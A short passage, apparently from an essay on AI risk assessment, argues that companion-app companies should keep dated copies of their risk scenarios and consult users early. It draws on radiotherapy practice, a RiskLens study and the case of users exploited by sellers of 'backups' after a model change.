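Any company can take two easier precautions. It can adopt the radiotherapy department's rule of never downgrading a risk merely because nobody has reported it. It can also save a dated copy of its scenarios before anyone reads the incident records, since capture–recapture estimates are of little use once one list has influenced the other.

Companies can also ask people too late. Attached users who are asked only to correct the percentages in the staff's finished table can't add the website that sells backups, just as the widow in the red-teaming example had nowhere to report what she noticed. The RiskLens participants had more influence because Tang and colleagues let them change what the system compared, and the hospital's staff had a button for reporting problems that weren't on the list. The companion company could have asked its users a month before the model change how someone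 might take advantage of them. One of them might already have seen an advertisement for a backup.
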